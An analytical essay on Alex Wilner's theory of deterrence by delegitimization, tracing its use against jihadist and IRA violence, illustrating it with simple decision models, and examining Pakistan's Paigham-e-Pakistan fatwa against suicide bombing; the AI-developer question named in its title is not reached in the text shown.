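# Deterrence by delegitimization: the counterterrorism theory, its record, and whether it could restrain AI developers

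## Why terrorism seemed impossible to deter, and why militants need justifications

Deterrence by delegitimization means discouraging people from an act by attacking their religious, ideological or moral justification for it. Alex Wilner, a Canadian scholar of international security, named the idea in 2011, in work on terrorism. He proposed it as a third kind of deterrence, alongside the older methods of threatening to hurt an attacker and making the attack look likely to fail. It has mostly been used against violent groups, especially jihadist groups such as al-Qaeda. Whether it could also restrain AI developers, some of whom are small and hard to find, depends a good deal on why it succeeded or failed against those groups.

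### Threats, defences and demands

Deterrence means getting someone to choose not to act by changing what they expect to lose or gain by acting. Killing or jailing an attacker is therefore not deterring him, because he did not choose to stop.

Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it throughout the Cold War, each promising to answer a nuclear attack with another. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look likely to fail, so that even someone who doesn't fear punishment may decide it isn't worth trying. Guards, blast walls and airport searches can do this if would-be attackers know about them.

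Compellence is using threats or pressure to get someone to do something, or to stop what they are already doing. Pressing a group to end its bombing campaign is compellence, whereas deterrence would be pressing a group that has never attacked airliners to leave them alone. Successful compellence is easier to identify because observers can see the target change course. A deterred attacker does nothing, and so looks the same as someone who never meant to attack. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, expects this problem to keep causing political scientists "methodological heartache".

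Wilner's chapter in *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart) sets out the conditions that punishment and denial both need. The adversary must be rational enough to weigh a threat and adjust to it. The defender must communicate the threat and the behaviour it expects, and must appear able and willing to follow through. It helps to know who the adversary is, since a threat without a known target is hard to deliver and harder to carry out. The two sides must also share some preference for leaving each other alone.

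The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva emphasize that shared preference in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06). A threat to punish implies a promise to spare those who hold back. An adversary who expects the same treatment whatever he does has no reason to comply.

### The case that terrorists were beyond deterrence

Researchers have studied deterrence between states since the 1940s, but they began studying how to deter terrorists only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024). This work went against official opinion. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), President George W. Bush said that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". The White House issued a new National Security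 Strategy that September. Its chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* said that traditional deterrence would fail against an enemy whose soldiers sought martyrdom and whose best protection was having no state.

Trager and Zagorcheva group the sceptics' arguments into three. The first is that terrorists are irrational, so costs and benefits do not influence them. The second is that they are rational but so committed that they will accept death, which leaves nothing worse to threaten. The third is that they might fear retaliation but have no "return address", so no one can direct it at them.

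Washington's own policy also made deterrence harder. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, pointed out that deterrence is ordinarily a trade, in which an adversary holds back and is spared in return, but that the United States was trying to eradicate al-Qaeda and al-Qaeda knew it. Wilner similarly asks whether al-Qaeda's leaders could have believed that ending their attacks would end the hunt for them.

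Researchers disagree about whether September 11 supports the sceptics' view that terrorists cannot be deterred. Davis and Jenkins call the attacks a profound failure of deterrence, while Wilner replies that nobody had seriously tried to deter al-Qaeda. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, President Clinton fired cruise missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan, but Osama bin Laden continued to describe the United States as a paper tiger. Davis and Jenkins partly agree with Wilner, since they also think that al-Qaeda's leaders saw the United States as weak. If so, the attacks are poor evidence of what a credible threat would have done.

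A weakness of denial is that attackers can switch methods. Security staff learned to find box cutters and then shoe bombs, and in 2006 the police broke up a plot to destroy airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives. Wilner asks whether better defences had really influenced the plotters or only taught them to change their method. By then the Bush administration had begun to change its position on deterrence. In May 2006 the president said at West Point that terrorists "cannot be deterred", but that September a government strategy called for a range of deterrence strategies fitted to each adversary.

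### A terrorist group as a system

The Pentagon's research agency asked Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND, an American research institute, for a framework for deterring terrorists. They concluded that the concept of deterrence was "both too limiting and too naive" and that "influence" would serve better, by which they meant everything from co-opting people to crushing them. Their more useful step was to treat al-Qaeda as many actors rather than one: leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers, friendly governments, sympathetic populations and religious figures. They then asked which of these actors a given effort might influence, under what circumstances, and what it might keep them from doing.

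People in a terrorist movement vary a lot in what they have to lose. Bin Laden may have felt that he had nothing to lose, but some of his financiers had wealth, family and standing. A foot soldier might be glad to die for the cause but not in a bungled attack. Clerics who preached for the cause had power and status. Some of the measures that Davis and Jenkins list are already attempts at delegitimization, because they try to discredit the financiers' cause within Islam and society, or the religious leaders themselves.

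Trager and Zagorcheva used this picture to answer each of the three sceptical claims. On rationality, they argue that deterrence requires only that costs and benefits influence people enough, and that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics to suit them. Wilner gives the example of Hassan Nasrallah, who led the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. After the 2006 war with Israel, Nasrallah said that Hezbollah would not have seized the Israeli soldiers whose capture set off the war had it known what would follow. He was speaking to a country that had just lived through a month of fighting, so he may not have meant it, but the statement still suggests that he weighed costs.

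On motivation, they treat an attack as a long process with many points at which someone can decline to go on. Write $p$ for the chance that the plot ends in a successful attack and $B$ for how much the person values that success. Write $q$ for the chance of getting caught at this stage and $C$ for the cost of the punishment. The person holds back when

$$qC > pB.$$

Early on, $p$ is small. Suppose it is one in ten when a plotter first asks a financier for money, and nine in ten on the morning of the attack. The expected gain at the start is then a ninth of what it is at the end, so a ninth of the expected punishment is enough to outweigh it. A government therefore does better to threaten financiers early in a plot than to threaten the bomber just before the attack. State sponsors are also easier to find, which partly solves the return-address problem. Financiers are often hard to track down,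 though Trager and Zagorcheva note that governments have succeeded when they made it a priority.

The inequality is little help when $B$ is enormous, as it may be for someone who thinks that God has ordered the attack. Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring such people by threatening their political cause. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its aims on the condition that it keep away from al-Qaeda. This approach can work when a group has local goals that the deterring state can tolerate, but it is less useful when the group's goals leave no room for a bargain.

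Their definition of deterrence also excludes persuasion, because it requires the deterring state to impose the costs. On that definition, a preacher who convinces a recruit that bombing is a sin has not deterred him. Wilner prefers a broader definition. He borrows from Michael Quinlan, a British writer on deterrence, the observation that political groups value things besides territory and physical assets, and he counts ideological and religious legitimacy among them. If a group values its legitimacy, the prospect of losing it is a cost. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects who has to act. A state can bomb a camp or freeze a bank account on its own, but only the people whose approval, money, recruits or shelter the group depends on can grant or withdraw its legitimacy, and no government commands them.

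### What a jihadist group has to explain

Davis and Jenkins also analyzed an individual's decision to become a martyr. He has to feel that the future is intolerable without action, believe that he will be rewarded in heaven and that his family will gain or at least not suffer too much, and be certain that the act is righteous. They thought it at least possible to attack these beliefs "in the realm of ideas", but warned that it was naive to expect to stigmatize terrorism out of existence easily.

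The certainty takes some producing, because a suicide attack on a crowd runs into three prohibitions in Islamic law.

The first is on suicide, which jurists generally regard as a sin. Translators disagree about whether verse 4:29 of the Qur'an forbids it. An article in Middle East Quarterly, which an American advocacy group publishes, reviews a list of translations from the 1940s and finds that eight read the verse as forbidding suicide, five read it as forbidding the killing of fellow Muslims, and seven note that it could mean either. Rather than rely on the grammar, militants have mostly called the act a "martyrdom operation" and compared the bomber to a warrior who charges alone into the enemy's ranks, which jurists have allowed. Contrario ICL's *The convenient truth behind Suicide Attacks in Islamic legal texts* gives the standard objection that the warrior expects the enemy to kill him,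 while the bomber kills himself.

Islamic law also protects non-combatants, so militants search medieval scholars' writings for exceptions or justify their attacks as retaliation. Davis and Jenkins quote Sulaiman Abu Ghaith, an al-Qaeda spokesman, who claimed a right to use chemical and biological weapons because, he said, American ones had already sickened Muslims.

The last prohibition is on killing Muslims, and it most constrains groups that fight in Muslim countries, where most people near any bomb are Muslims. Militants usually get around it through takfir, which means declaring a professed Muslim an unbeliever, so that the prohibition still stands but no longer protects the victims. According to a summary on the blog Vridar (2013), the political scientist Mohammed Hafez found that jihadist writers repeatedly reclassify most Muslims as apostates or infidels, rename suicide as martyrdom,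 and use medieval texts to excuse the deaths of civilians, including Muslims.

A group that bombs a Baghdad market needs all of these answers at once, and if any one fails, the bombing is a crime on the group's own terms. The prohibitions restrained people for a time, but militants can evidently build new justifications. Sunni radicals of the 1970s and 1980s mostly held that a fighter might die in an attack but should not set out to die, and that Muslim civilians were off limits. Suicide attacks spread among them later, after revolutionary Iran had supplied a model of deliberate martyrdom. By 2018 the restraint had largely gone, and Hafez (2018), in *Apologia for Suicide*, describes suicide attacks as a once controversial tactic that had become normal for militant Islamists.

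Leaders may not believe the justifications they publish, and a group may choose its tactic first and look for a justification afterwards. But somebody still wants that justification, whether a recruit about to kill himself, a donor, or a family deciding whether to hide a fighter. Davis and Jenkins themselves report that terrorists worry about their constituencies and sometimes back away from tactics that seem to have gone too far.

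### Who may answer

Militants often put their justifications in the form of a fatwa, an opinion on Islamic law. The introduction to *Defending the Civilians* (2014), al-Akiti's fatwa against killing civilians, defines the term as a "response by a qualified Muslim Scholar". A fatwa binds only those who accept that scholar's authority. Sunni Islam, the branch to which al-Qaeda belongs, has no pope or supreme court. Governments appoint official jurists, and old centers of learning such as al-Azhar in Cairo have great prestige, but a believer who distrusts one scholar's answer can ask another scholar.

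Salafis are Sunnis who try to live by the example of the first Muslims. The Qur'an and the record of Muhammad's practice contain many rules but do not directly address many modern questions, so someone has to work out how the rules apply. Wiktorowicz (2005), in *Genealogy of Radical Islam*, calls that work inherently subjective. Radicals and the majority of Salafis share their scriptures and still disagree about bombing civilians.

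So bin Laden, who had no standing as a jurist, could announce in 1998 that killing Americans, including civilians, was "an individual duty for every Muslim" able to do it, and have people accept this as law. Omar Abdul Rahman, a trained Egyptian cleric, issued a fatwa from an American prison telling Muslims to sink American ships and bring down American planes. For the same reason, clerics who later ruled against suicide attacks could not settle the question. Their rulings could persuade only people who already trusted them or had not yet decided whom to trust.

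### The same need in a secular group

Wilner quotes Jenkins as saying that the terrorists of the past, unlike today's, "had a sense of morality, a self-image, operational codes". This seems to exaggerate the contrast with al-Qaeda, which took great trouble over its religious rulings, but it describes the older groups correctly. The Provisional IRA, which fought for nearly three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland, is a good example. It had no scripture to interpret, and Catholic bishops condemned it.

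The IRA justified its violence on constitutional grounds. It held that the Irish republican parliament of 1921 had been the last lawful government of the whole island, and that the surviving loyal members had passed their authority to the IRA's ruling council in 1938. By this reasoning, IRA volunteers were soldiers of a legitimate state and their killings were acts of war. The IRA also had to define whom its soldiers could kill, and in the 1980s it widened its list of "legitimate targets" to include builders and suppliers who worked for the security forces. This turned civilians into combatants, much as takfir turns Muslims into unbelievers. In 2002 the IRA apologised to the families of the "non-combatants" it had killed, a word that left its defence of the other killings intact.

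## How attacking a justification is supposed to change a decision

If a violent group needs a justification, damaging that justification should make violence harder to choose. Wilner sketched this idea in his 2008 paper and developed it into a theory in a 2011 article, *Deterring the Undeterrable*. The article defines delegitimization as aiming to make an adversary less likely to achieve his goals by discrediting the beliefs that guide his actions. Goldman quotes this definition in *Navigating Deterrence* (2015).

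Wilner then applied the theory to al-Qaeda with Jerry Mark Long, who had written about the group's strategic culture. In *Delegitimizing al-Qaida* (2014), Long and Wilner argue that the group recruited through a metanarrative, a single story that explained both Islamic history and the day's news. Followers took their identity from this story, and it made the killing look respectable to a wider public. If people stop believing it, al-Qaeda loses followers, which its leaders presumably want to avoid.

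### The steps of the argument

The theory has four steps. Somebody publicly disputes the group's justification. Part of the group's audience accepts the criticism. Supporters then withdraw their money, shelter or approval, or a recruit preparing an attack comes to feel that it would be wrong. Finally, the group's leader or the recruit decides not to attack.

Long and Wilner want critics to use the "same logic, language, and related cultural inputs" as the group they are criticizing, a phrase Wilner repeats in his 2024 chapter in Ouellet and colleagues' volume. A jihadist's supporters may care that a bombing broke Islamic law even if they don't care that it broke the Geneva Conventions. Long had earlier made a related point about bin Laden, who interpreted scripture without a jurist's training. Bin Laden could depart from established scholars, but he was "not free to give just any interpretation",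 because his followers had to recognize the result as Islamic.

According to Wilner's 2008 paper, some Islamist scholars complained after September 11 that bin Laden had not given enough warning, had not offered Americans the chance to convert, and had not obtained adequate religious authority to kill so many people. These objections came from inside a tradition that permits holy war, so his supporters could not easily dismiss them as Western propaganda. But a group can meet all three objections and still attack, by issuing a warning, inviting the enemy to convert, and finding a willing scholar. If critics object to any deliberate killing of civilians, the group can satisfy them only by not attacking civilians. How much a criticism restrains a group therefore depends on what would satisfy the critics, as well as on how many people agree with them.

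The later steps can fail too. People may accept the criticism but keep paying the group, out of fear or because nobody else protects them. The group may also have income that doesn't depend on approval. Wilner's diagram of a terrorist organization includes the drug trade and the black market as sources of money. Even if each of the four steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in four.

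When a group loses supporters after a massacre, the loss deters further massacres only if the group's leader expects to lose support again before deciding whether to order the next one, or if another group's leader learns from what happened. Long and Wilner therefore emphasize fear, arguing that leaders may hold back because they fear "narrative collapse" or a backlash among the people they claim to fight for.

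### A recruit's decision

A recruit can change his mind just because he concludes, or begins to suspect, that the attack is a sin, even if no one withdraws support from him.

The theory can therefore apply even to a bomber whose expected reward is too great for any punishment to outweigh, because religious criticism casts doubt on the reward itself. He expects paradise for martyrdom, but he may be damned if the bombing is suicide or murder. Suppose he wants paradise as much as he dreads hell. He should then go ahead only if he thinks the militants' scholar is more likely to be right than wrong. If he dreads hell three times as much, he needs to be more than 75% confident that the scholar is right. On these assumptions, a critic can deter him by creating enough doubt, without fully persuading him. But few recruits reason in percentages, and one who has spent months among people who all agree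 with the scholar may be close to certain.

Drawing on Quinlan, Wilner also observes that suicide bombers value the respect of their families, communities and fellow believers. He suggests that some recruits would think twice if those people called bombers cowards instead of heroes. A recruit who has decided that bombing is wrong will hold back even when nobody would find out, but one who only fears disgrace may still think it is right, and may go ahead if he cares only what his comrades think.

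Which attacks a religious objection can stop also depends on what it forbids. Someone who accepts only that he must not kill himself can still plant a roadside bomb and leave. Suicide bombings made up 360 of the roughly 11,000 terrorist attacks in 2005, according to Wilner's 2008 paper.

### A group's decision

A leader may feel none of the recruit's doubts and hold back anyway, because he needs other people. The following model puts this in a simple form. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Wilner nor Long proposed it. The group attacks if

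$$pB - C - aL > 0,$$

where $p$ and $B$ are again the chance and the value of success, this time for the group. $C$ now stands for the ordinary cost, such as equipment, dead fighters and retaliation. The share of the audience that accepts the condemnation, and withdraws its support because of the attack, is $a$. $L$ is what the group would lose if the whole audience withdrew.

Let $p = 0.5$, $B = 100$ and $C = 30$. Before anyone condemns it, the attack is worth $50 - 30 = 20$ to the group. The result then depends on $a$ and $L$:

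| Share that withdraws ($a$) | Loss if everyone withdrew ($L$) | Expected loss ($aL$) | Value of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 24 | −4 | Hold back |
| 0.1 | 80 | 8 | +12 | Attack |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | +14 | Attack |

With $L = 80$, the critics need to win over more than a quarter of the audience ($20/80 = 0.25$). With $L = 20$, even unanimous condemnation only makes the group indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If $L$ is below 20, the criticism cannot deter the group, however persuasive it is. Wilner quotes the political scientists Achen and Snidal making the same point about deterrence theory in general, that it implies some conceivable punishment would deter, but not that any feasible one would.

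The effect of criticism on a group depends on how well the critics persuade the public and how much the group needs that public's support. A movement that governs towns and collects donations has far more to lose if support falls than a self-funded cell of five people.

The model treats all supporters as equal, although losing ten rich donors may hurt a group more than losing thousands of people who never did anything for it. This matters for the strategy Long calls winning "the middle", the people who neither fully support al-Qaeda nor fully reject it. He expects their defection to shrink al-Qaeda's pool of recruits and its funding, but funding will shrink only if some of it comes from them.

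The model also assumes that the leader knows $a$, but in practice he acts on a guess. If 30% of his audience would leave but his loyal advisers tell him only 10% would, he will attack when he should have held back. The group will then lose supporters, but the criticism won't have prevented the attack.

Wilner cites the political scientist Gary Schaub's observation that inaction is not always neutral for the person under threat. We can account for this by replacing the zero on the right-hand side with $V$, the value of not attacking. If holding back would drive the group's hard-liners to a more violent rival, $V$ might be −10. The group in the top row of the table would then attack, since losing 4 is better than losing 10. But if a peaceful route offered the group some of what it wanted, $V$ might be +15, and even the group in the second row, which stands to gain 12 from attacking, would hold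 back.

### Condemning an act and condemning a group

Condemnation may hurt a group badly, but it gives the group no reason to refrain from attacking if its supporters will leave either way. In the top row of the table, attacking was worth −4 and doing nothing was worth zero, so the group held back. If the same supporters leave anyway, doing nothing is worth −24, so the group is 20 better off attacking. The loss of support no longer affects the choice because it lowers the value of both options equally.

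The deterrent is the support a group would lose by attacking minus the support it would lose by holding back. If 30% of the audience would abandon the group after an attack, but 20% would abandon it anyway, only the remaining 10% counts. With $L = 80$, the deterrent is 8, which is too small to outweigh an attack worth 20.

This is the usual requirement that a threat must spare those who comply, applied to reputation. Goldman quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's version, that coercive violence has to be "avoidable by accommodation", and illustrates it with Libya in 2011. In early March President Obama said that Muammar Gaddafi had "lost the legitimacy to lead, and he must leave". About two weeks later Obama said that Gaddafi had a choice, and threatened military action if he did not comply with a United Nations resolution to protect civilians. A ruler already told to go has little reason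 to think that sparing a city will save him. Goldman suggests that the intervention may have convinced Gaddafi that he could only fight to the end or surrender unconditionally. The pressure on Gaddafi was mainly military, so the case is not a test of delegitimization, but his position was much like that of a group that its critics will denounce whatever it does.

John Sawyer, a counterterrorism scholar quoted in Wilner's 2024 chapter, likewise distinguishes attacks on a terrorist group from attacks on a particular behaviour. Arguing that al-Qaeda perverts Islamic doctrine is an attack on the group. Sawyer expects it to shrink the pool of recruits generally, and he classes it as offensive action rather than deterrence. Publicizing the number of Muslims al-Qaeda has killed is an attack on a behaviour. Unlike the doctrinal argument, it gives al-Qaeda a reason to change how it fights, because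 the group can reduce the damage by killing fewer Muslims.

Sawyer concedes that a group's legitimacy is hard to separate from the legitimacy of its acts, since people judge each by the other. Publicizing al-Qaeda's killing of Muslims also damages the group's reputation, and supporters who leave in disgust may not return when the killing stops. A government can still put more emphasis on the acts by naming the behaviour it wants to end and acknowledging when a group has ended it, though few governments would want to praise al-Qaeda for restraint.

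The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a campaign against a group drives away most of its supporters, so that $L$ falls from 80 to 20. The group is now poorer and probably less capable, but it also has less to lose, and in the table this change switches the group's decision from restraint to attack. A government may reasonably accept that trade if the weakened group can hardly mount an attack. It should then describe the result as weakening the group, and not expect restraint from whoever is left.

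In *Talking about terror*, Chowdhury and Krebs (2010) discuss what governments should say during an insurgency. They argue that defeating terrorist insurgents in the long run requires undermining the legitimacy of political violence while opening space for a less violent politics that people still regard as legitimate. In the model, this increases both $aL$ and $V$. A government that denounces the cause along with the bombing leaves the group's supporters with no respectable way to pursue what they want.

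An alternative matters more when the government asks more of a group. Sin distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic from deterring it as a strategy. The first means getting a group to give up a particular kind of attack or target, and the second means getting it to stop relying on terrorism altogether, preferably in favour of non-violence. To deter the strategy, Sin thinks a government should rely mainly on incentives, with punishment in the background, and show the group an alternative that the group itself would consider better.

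Condemning one kind of violence may move a group to another. Sin warns that a group might give up terrorism and turn to "pure insurgency", meaning attacks only on legitimate military targets. This would be a natural result of a delegitimization campaign focused on civilian deaths, since an argument against bombing markets gives nobody a reason to stop shooting soldiers. People who wanted to protect civilians could call the campaign a success even if the army under attack saw no improvement.

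### Denial, punishment or persuasion

Long and Wilner distinguish delegitimization from punishment and denial because it targets "what terrorists believe rather than what they value or want". Several later writers, whose views Wilner summarized in 2024, instead classify it as a form of either punishment or denial.

Christina van Kuijck, drawing on social psychology, describes delegitimization as taking away an adversary's actual or potential support, so that friendly and neutral audiences don't consent to what the adversary does. Wilner reads this as a form of denial. Janice Gross Stein and Ron Levi, drawing on criminology, call delegitimization one of governments' "deterrence-by-denial strategies". Tim Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik write instead about social and psychological costs, which brings delegitimization closer to punishment.

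These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different effects. If villagers stop hiding fighters, attacks become more likely to fail, which is denial. In the model, a fall in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.3 is enough to eliminate the whole value of 20. If donors leave in disgust and the group is poorer for years even though its attack succeeded, the loss works like a punishment, though donors inflict it rather than a government. If a recruit concludes that a successful bombing would be a crime, $B$ itself falls or becomes negative, even though nobody has blocked or threatened him. This last effect is Long and Wilner's best case for a third category.

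Wilner's descriptions leave unclear how delegitimization deters. His 2011 definition is about lowering the adversary's chance of achieving his goals, which sounds like denial, but Goldman, summarizing the same idea, writes about raising the cost. When Wilner extends the theory to international norms in 2024, he assigns restraint from moral conviction to delegitimization and lists the fear of condemnation, censure and punishment separately. Taken strictly, that division would exclude the leader who holds back for fear of a backlash, even though this kind of leader is central to Wilner's article with Long.

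The one practical consequence of the classification is that the cancelling problem applies to any loss of support that works as a punishment, because a punishment works only if the target can escape it by complying. The problem does not apply to conscience in the same way. Someone who believes an act is sinful can avoid the sin by not committing it, and needs no promise from anyone.

One objection is that some of this is not deterrence at all. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article about denial, quotes a traditional definition by the political scientists George and Smoke (1974), in which an aggressor holds back because the costs or risks of acting "outweigh its benefits". A recruit who fears hell fits that definition, but one who has come to think that murder is wrong fits it less well, because he may not be weighing anything. Trager and Zagorcheva's stricter definition excludes both recruits,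 while Wilner's includes them.

In 2008 Wilner called Davis and Jenkins's distinction between deterrence and influence "a little disingenuous", arguing that deterrence has always been a way of influencing opponents. That is true, but it doesn't follow that all influence is deterrence. If it were, a happy childhood that kept someone from terrorism would count as deterrence, and the theory would be very hard to refute. A narrower test is whether someone who could have carried out the act, and had some inclination to, decided against it at least partly because its justification had been attacked. Both recruits meet this test, but a group that merely ran out of bomb-makers does not.

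Wilner conceded in 2024 that the concept was "still rather fuzzy" and that it was unclear whether and how it connected to punishment and denial. Some of the fuzziness comes from applying the concept too broadly. One application he discusses is the Dutch trial over the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Cees van Doorn and Theo Brinkel argue that the evidence disclosed in court deters by delegitimization because it discredits Russian accounts of what happened. But those accounts were mostly disputes about facts, and proving that someone lied about an attack is different from persuading his supporters that the attack was wrong.

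He also acknowledged that researchers had published very little empirical work, and could name only his article with Long, some findings by van Kuijck on radicalization, and the study of Flight 17. His article with Long is a qualitative study of a single group, al-Qaeda, which had already supplied many of the examples in his 2008 paper. The article can show that the theory makes sense of al-Qaeda's behaviour, but it is a weak test of whether the theory would hold for a group he had not already drawn examples from. Wilner regards the disagreements over the concept as a sign of healthy growth, but they make the concept harder to test, since researchers who disagree about what delegitimization is will also disagree about whether it has worked.

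### What would count as evidence

A group's restraint does not reveal the reason for it, as two examples involving poison in Wilner's 2008 paper illustrate. Abu Shannab, a leader of the Palestinian group Hamas, told followers that using poison violated Islamic teachings. Al-Qaeda reportedly planned a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003, but according to former CIA director George Tenet, bin Laden's deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri called it off because it wasn't inspiring enough to follow September 11. A moral objection may have restrained Hamas, while Zawahiri seems to have objected that the attack would look feeble.

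For this reason Lebow and Stein, two critics of deterrence theory whom Wilner cites, require evidence both that the challenger considered an attack and that the defender tried to deter it. For delegitimization, one would also want evidence that the criticism reached the person who decided. Researchers seldom have all of this, so they measure something earlier in the process. The possible outcomes form a ladder, from those furthest from an attack to the attacks themselves:

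1. Attitudes: whether people think worse of the group or its violence. Surveys can measure this fairly cheaply, but behaviour may not follow. An American information campaign in Afghanistan presented soldiers as friendly family men, and local attitudes towards them improved, yet roadside bombings increased. Some of the people making and transporting the bombs did it for money, and the pictures of comfortable American life made them want to earn enough to emigrate. Criticism can also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to think for themselves.

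2. Intentions: whether people say they would join, give money or take part in an attack. This is closer to a decision, but most people who express sympathy for violence never act on it, and those who are planning something have good reason to lie.

3. Recruitment: whether fewer people join, and in a broader sense whether fewer donate or offer shelter. This is real behaviour, though arrests, border controls and competition from other groups affect it as well. A group may also lose half its recruits and still have enough for its next attack.

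4. Choice of targets: whether a group that can still attack stops attacking certain people or gives up certain weapons. This is the best place to look for the effect of condemning an act, because the continuing attacks show that the group has not simply lost the ability to fight. It is still necessary to rule out practical reasons for the change, such as better guards at the old targets.

5. Number of attacks: whether there is less violence overall. This is closest to what the public cares about, but the hardest to credit to any one cause. Even the counting can mislead. According to figures in Wilner's 2008 paper, Hamas carried out four times as many attacks on Israelis in 2005 as in 2002, while their deadliness fell by a similar factor. Wilner attributes part of that fall to Israel's killing of skilled Hamas members, and mentions the West Bank barrier and the checkpoints as other influences.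 Someone counting attacks would have concluded that Hamas had become less restrained, and someone counting deaths that it had become more so, when it may simply have become less competent.

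## Rulings against suicide bombing by clerics outside the movement

Pakistan is a good place to look for these effects because its clerics have repeatedly ruled against suicide bombing since 2005, and bombers have kept attacking the country. The clerics are established scholars, such as seminary teachers and members of official councils. Their main opponent is the Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), or Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of militant groups that formed in 2007 and wants to replace the country's democracy with its own version of Islamic law.

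The best-known ruling is Paigham-e-Pakistan, or "Message of Pakistan". RFE/RL reported that 31 scholars signed its central fatwa in May 2017. The government unveiled the full document in January 2018, and The Algemeiner's *Pakistan Clerics Issue Fatwa Against Suicide Bombings* (2018) reported that more than 1,800 clerics backed it. The numbered list of names in the Islamic Research Institute's *Paigham-e-Pakistan* (2018) ends at 1,829. By early 2022 the total had passed 4,000, according to TRT World's *Paigham-e-Pakistan* (2022).

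### How the ruling argues

The scholars wrote the fatwa as answers to five questions. The questions describe groups that call Pakistan's government and army infidels for not applying Islamic law in full, and that recruit young people for suicide attacks on that basis. So the scholars have to decide whether Pakistan is an Islamic state before they address suicide attacks.

The scholars rule that Pakistan is an Islamic state, because its constitution begins by assigning sovereignty over the universe to God and forbids laws that contradict the Qur'an and Muhammad's example, and any citizen can challenge such a law in a religious court. They also rule that the government's failings in practice do not make its members unbelievers, and that declaring them unbelievers, known as takfir, is a sin.

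They argue that fighting the government is therefore rebellion, which Islamic law forbids. They quote a saying of Muhammad that a Muslim whose governor disobeys God should condemn the act but keep obeying the governor. They also call it every Muslim's duty to work for Islamic law, the militants' own goal, by peaceful and constitutional means. This offers the militants' supporters a respectable alternative to violence.

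They address suicide only after this. They cite verse 4:29 of the Qur'an, in the disputed reading that forbids killing oneself, and a saying that a man who kills himself with a steel weapon will stab himself with it in hell forever. They also cite verse 4:93, which threatens hell for deliberately killing a believer, and a saying that excludes from paradise anyone who kills a non-Muslim living peacefully in an Islamic state. A suicide attack in Pakistan therefore combines the crimes of suicide, murder and rebellion.

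Under the other answers, the army must fight the rebels, Muslims must help it, and sectarian killing is forbidden. A Karachi seminary added a note comparing the militants to the Kharijites, an early sect that declared other Muslims unbelievers and fought the caliph Ali.

All of this criticism uses the militants' own religious language, as Long and Wilner recommend. Combining three charges should also help deter a recruit who has doubts. The man in the earlier example will attack only if he is more than 75% confident that the militants are right. If he is 90% sure of their answer to each charge, and his doubts are independent, he is only about 73% sure that all three answers are right ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$), which is too low for him to attack.

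But the doubts are not independent. If Pakistan's rulers are apostates, fighting them is not rebellion and the soldiers who serve them are not innocent believers, so the man can reject two of the charges on the strength of one belief. He then needs only two answers to be right. If he is 90% sure of each, he is 81% sure of both ($0.9^2 = 0.81$), which is enough for him to go ahead. Whether the ruling deters him from attacking soldiers therefore depends largely on whether he accepts the scholars' view of the Pakistani constitution.

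Al-Qaeda had attacked this point years earlier. In a 130-page analysis of the constitution, which al-Qaeda's sympathizers could read in Urdu, Ayman al-Zawahiri argued that apostasy was built into the document. The scholars also left militants room to object to some of Pakistan's laws. Tufail Ahmad, a hostile critic writing for MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors media in the Muslim world, points out that the book describes only 95% of those laws as compliant with Islam.

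### How militants answer

Militants had long called the bomber's suicide martyrdom, and they have their own writings to counter the scholars'. A counterterrorism officer in Karachi told TRT World about a would-be bomber who had studied books by Asim Umar, the head of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, and by a local cleric. The books permitted suicide attacks on non-Muslims and even on Muslims allied with non-Muslims, which would include the soldiers of a government that works with the United States. The prisoner defended the TTP's position with many references to the Qur'an. This is one officer's account of one man, but it suggests that some bombers do want a religious argument and may already have learned how to answer the clerics' arguments before hearing them.

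Militants also attack the signatories. The Islamic State's Pakistan branch called them "false scholars" who had allied with the government to justify an American war on Islam. It denied that Pakistan was Islamic, since the country recognises international borders, hosts religious minorities and, in the group's view, does nothing for persecuted Muslims abroad. The TTP dismissed the document as "distorted Pakistan Studies", a reference to the school subject.

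Opponents of the fatwa can point to its ties to the Pakistani state. The title page names the Islamic Republic of Pakistan as the issuer, and the preface presents the document as the collective thinking of the state. In the key points, the scholars strongly support the army's operations and classify a breach of the national interest as high treason. The last 15 people listed are members of the Council of Islamic Ideology, an official body that advises the government on whether laws are Islamic.

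None of this shows that anyone signed insincerely. But a recruit who already thinks the government apostate will notice the scholars' ties to it, and political ties can also reduce clerics' authority among ordinary believers. In a survey experiment with more than 12,000 Sunni Muslims in eleven Middle Eastern countries, respondents attributed less religious authority to clerics with political connections, even when they agreed with the clerics' politics.

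The TTP's leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, said in a January 2023 video that the group had begun its jihad on the basis of Pakistani clerics' own earlier fatwas. If the group had since gone wrong, he said, the clerics should explain how, and he was ready to listen. This was a cleverer reply than calling the scholars servants of the state. In a column that appears in New Age Islam's *Tahrik-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP) Gets Strength from Madrasas* (2023), the Pakistani security analyst Muhammad Amir Rana considered Mehsud's argument a serious problem for the clerics. A speaker quoted by Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster, made a similar complaint, asking how Pakistani clerics' fatwas could have fed nearly half a century of turmoil when jihad was now forbidden in Pakistan.

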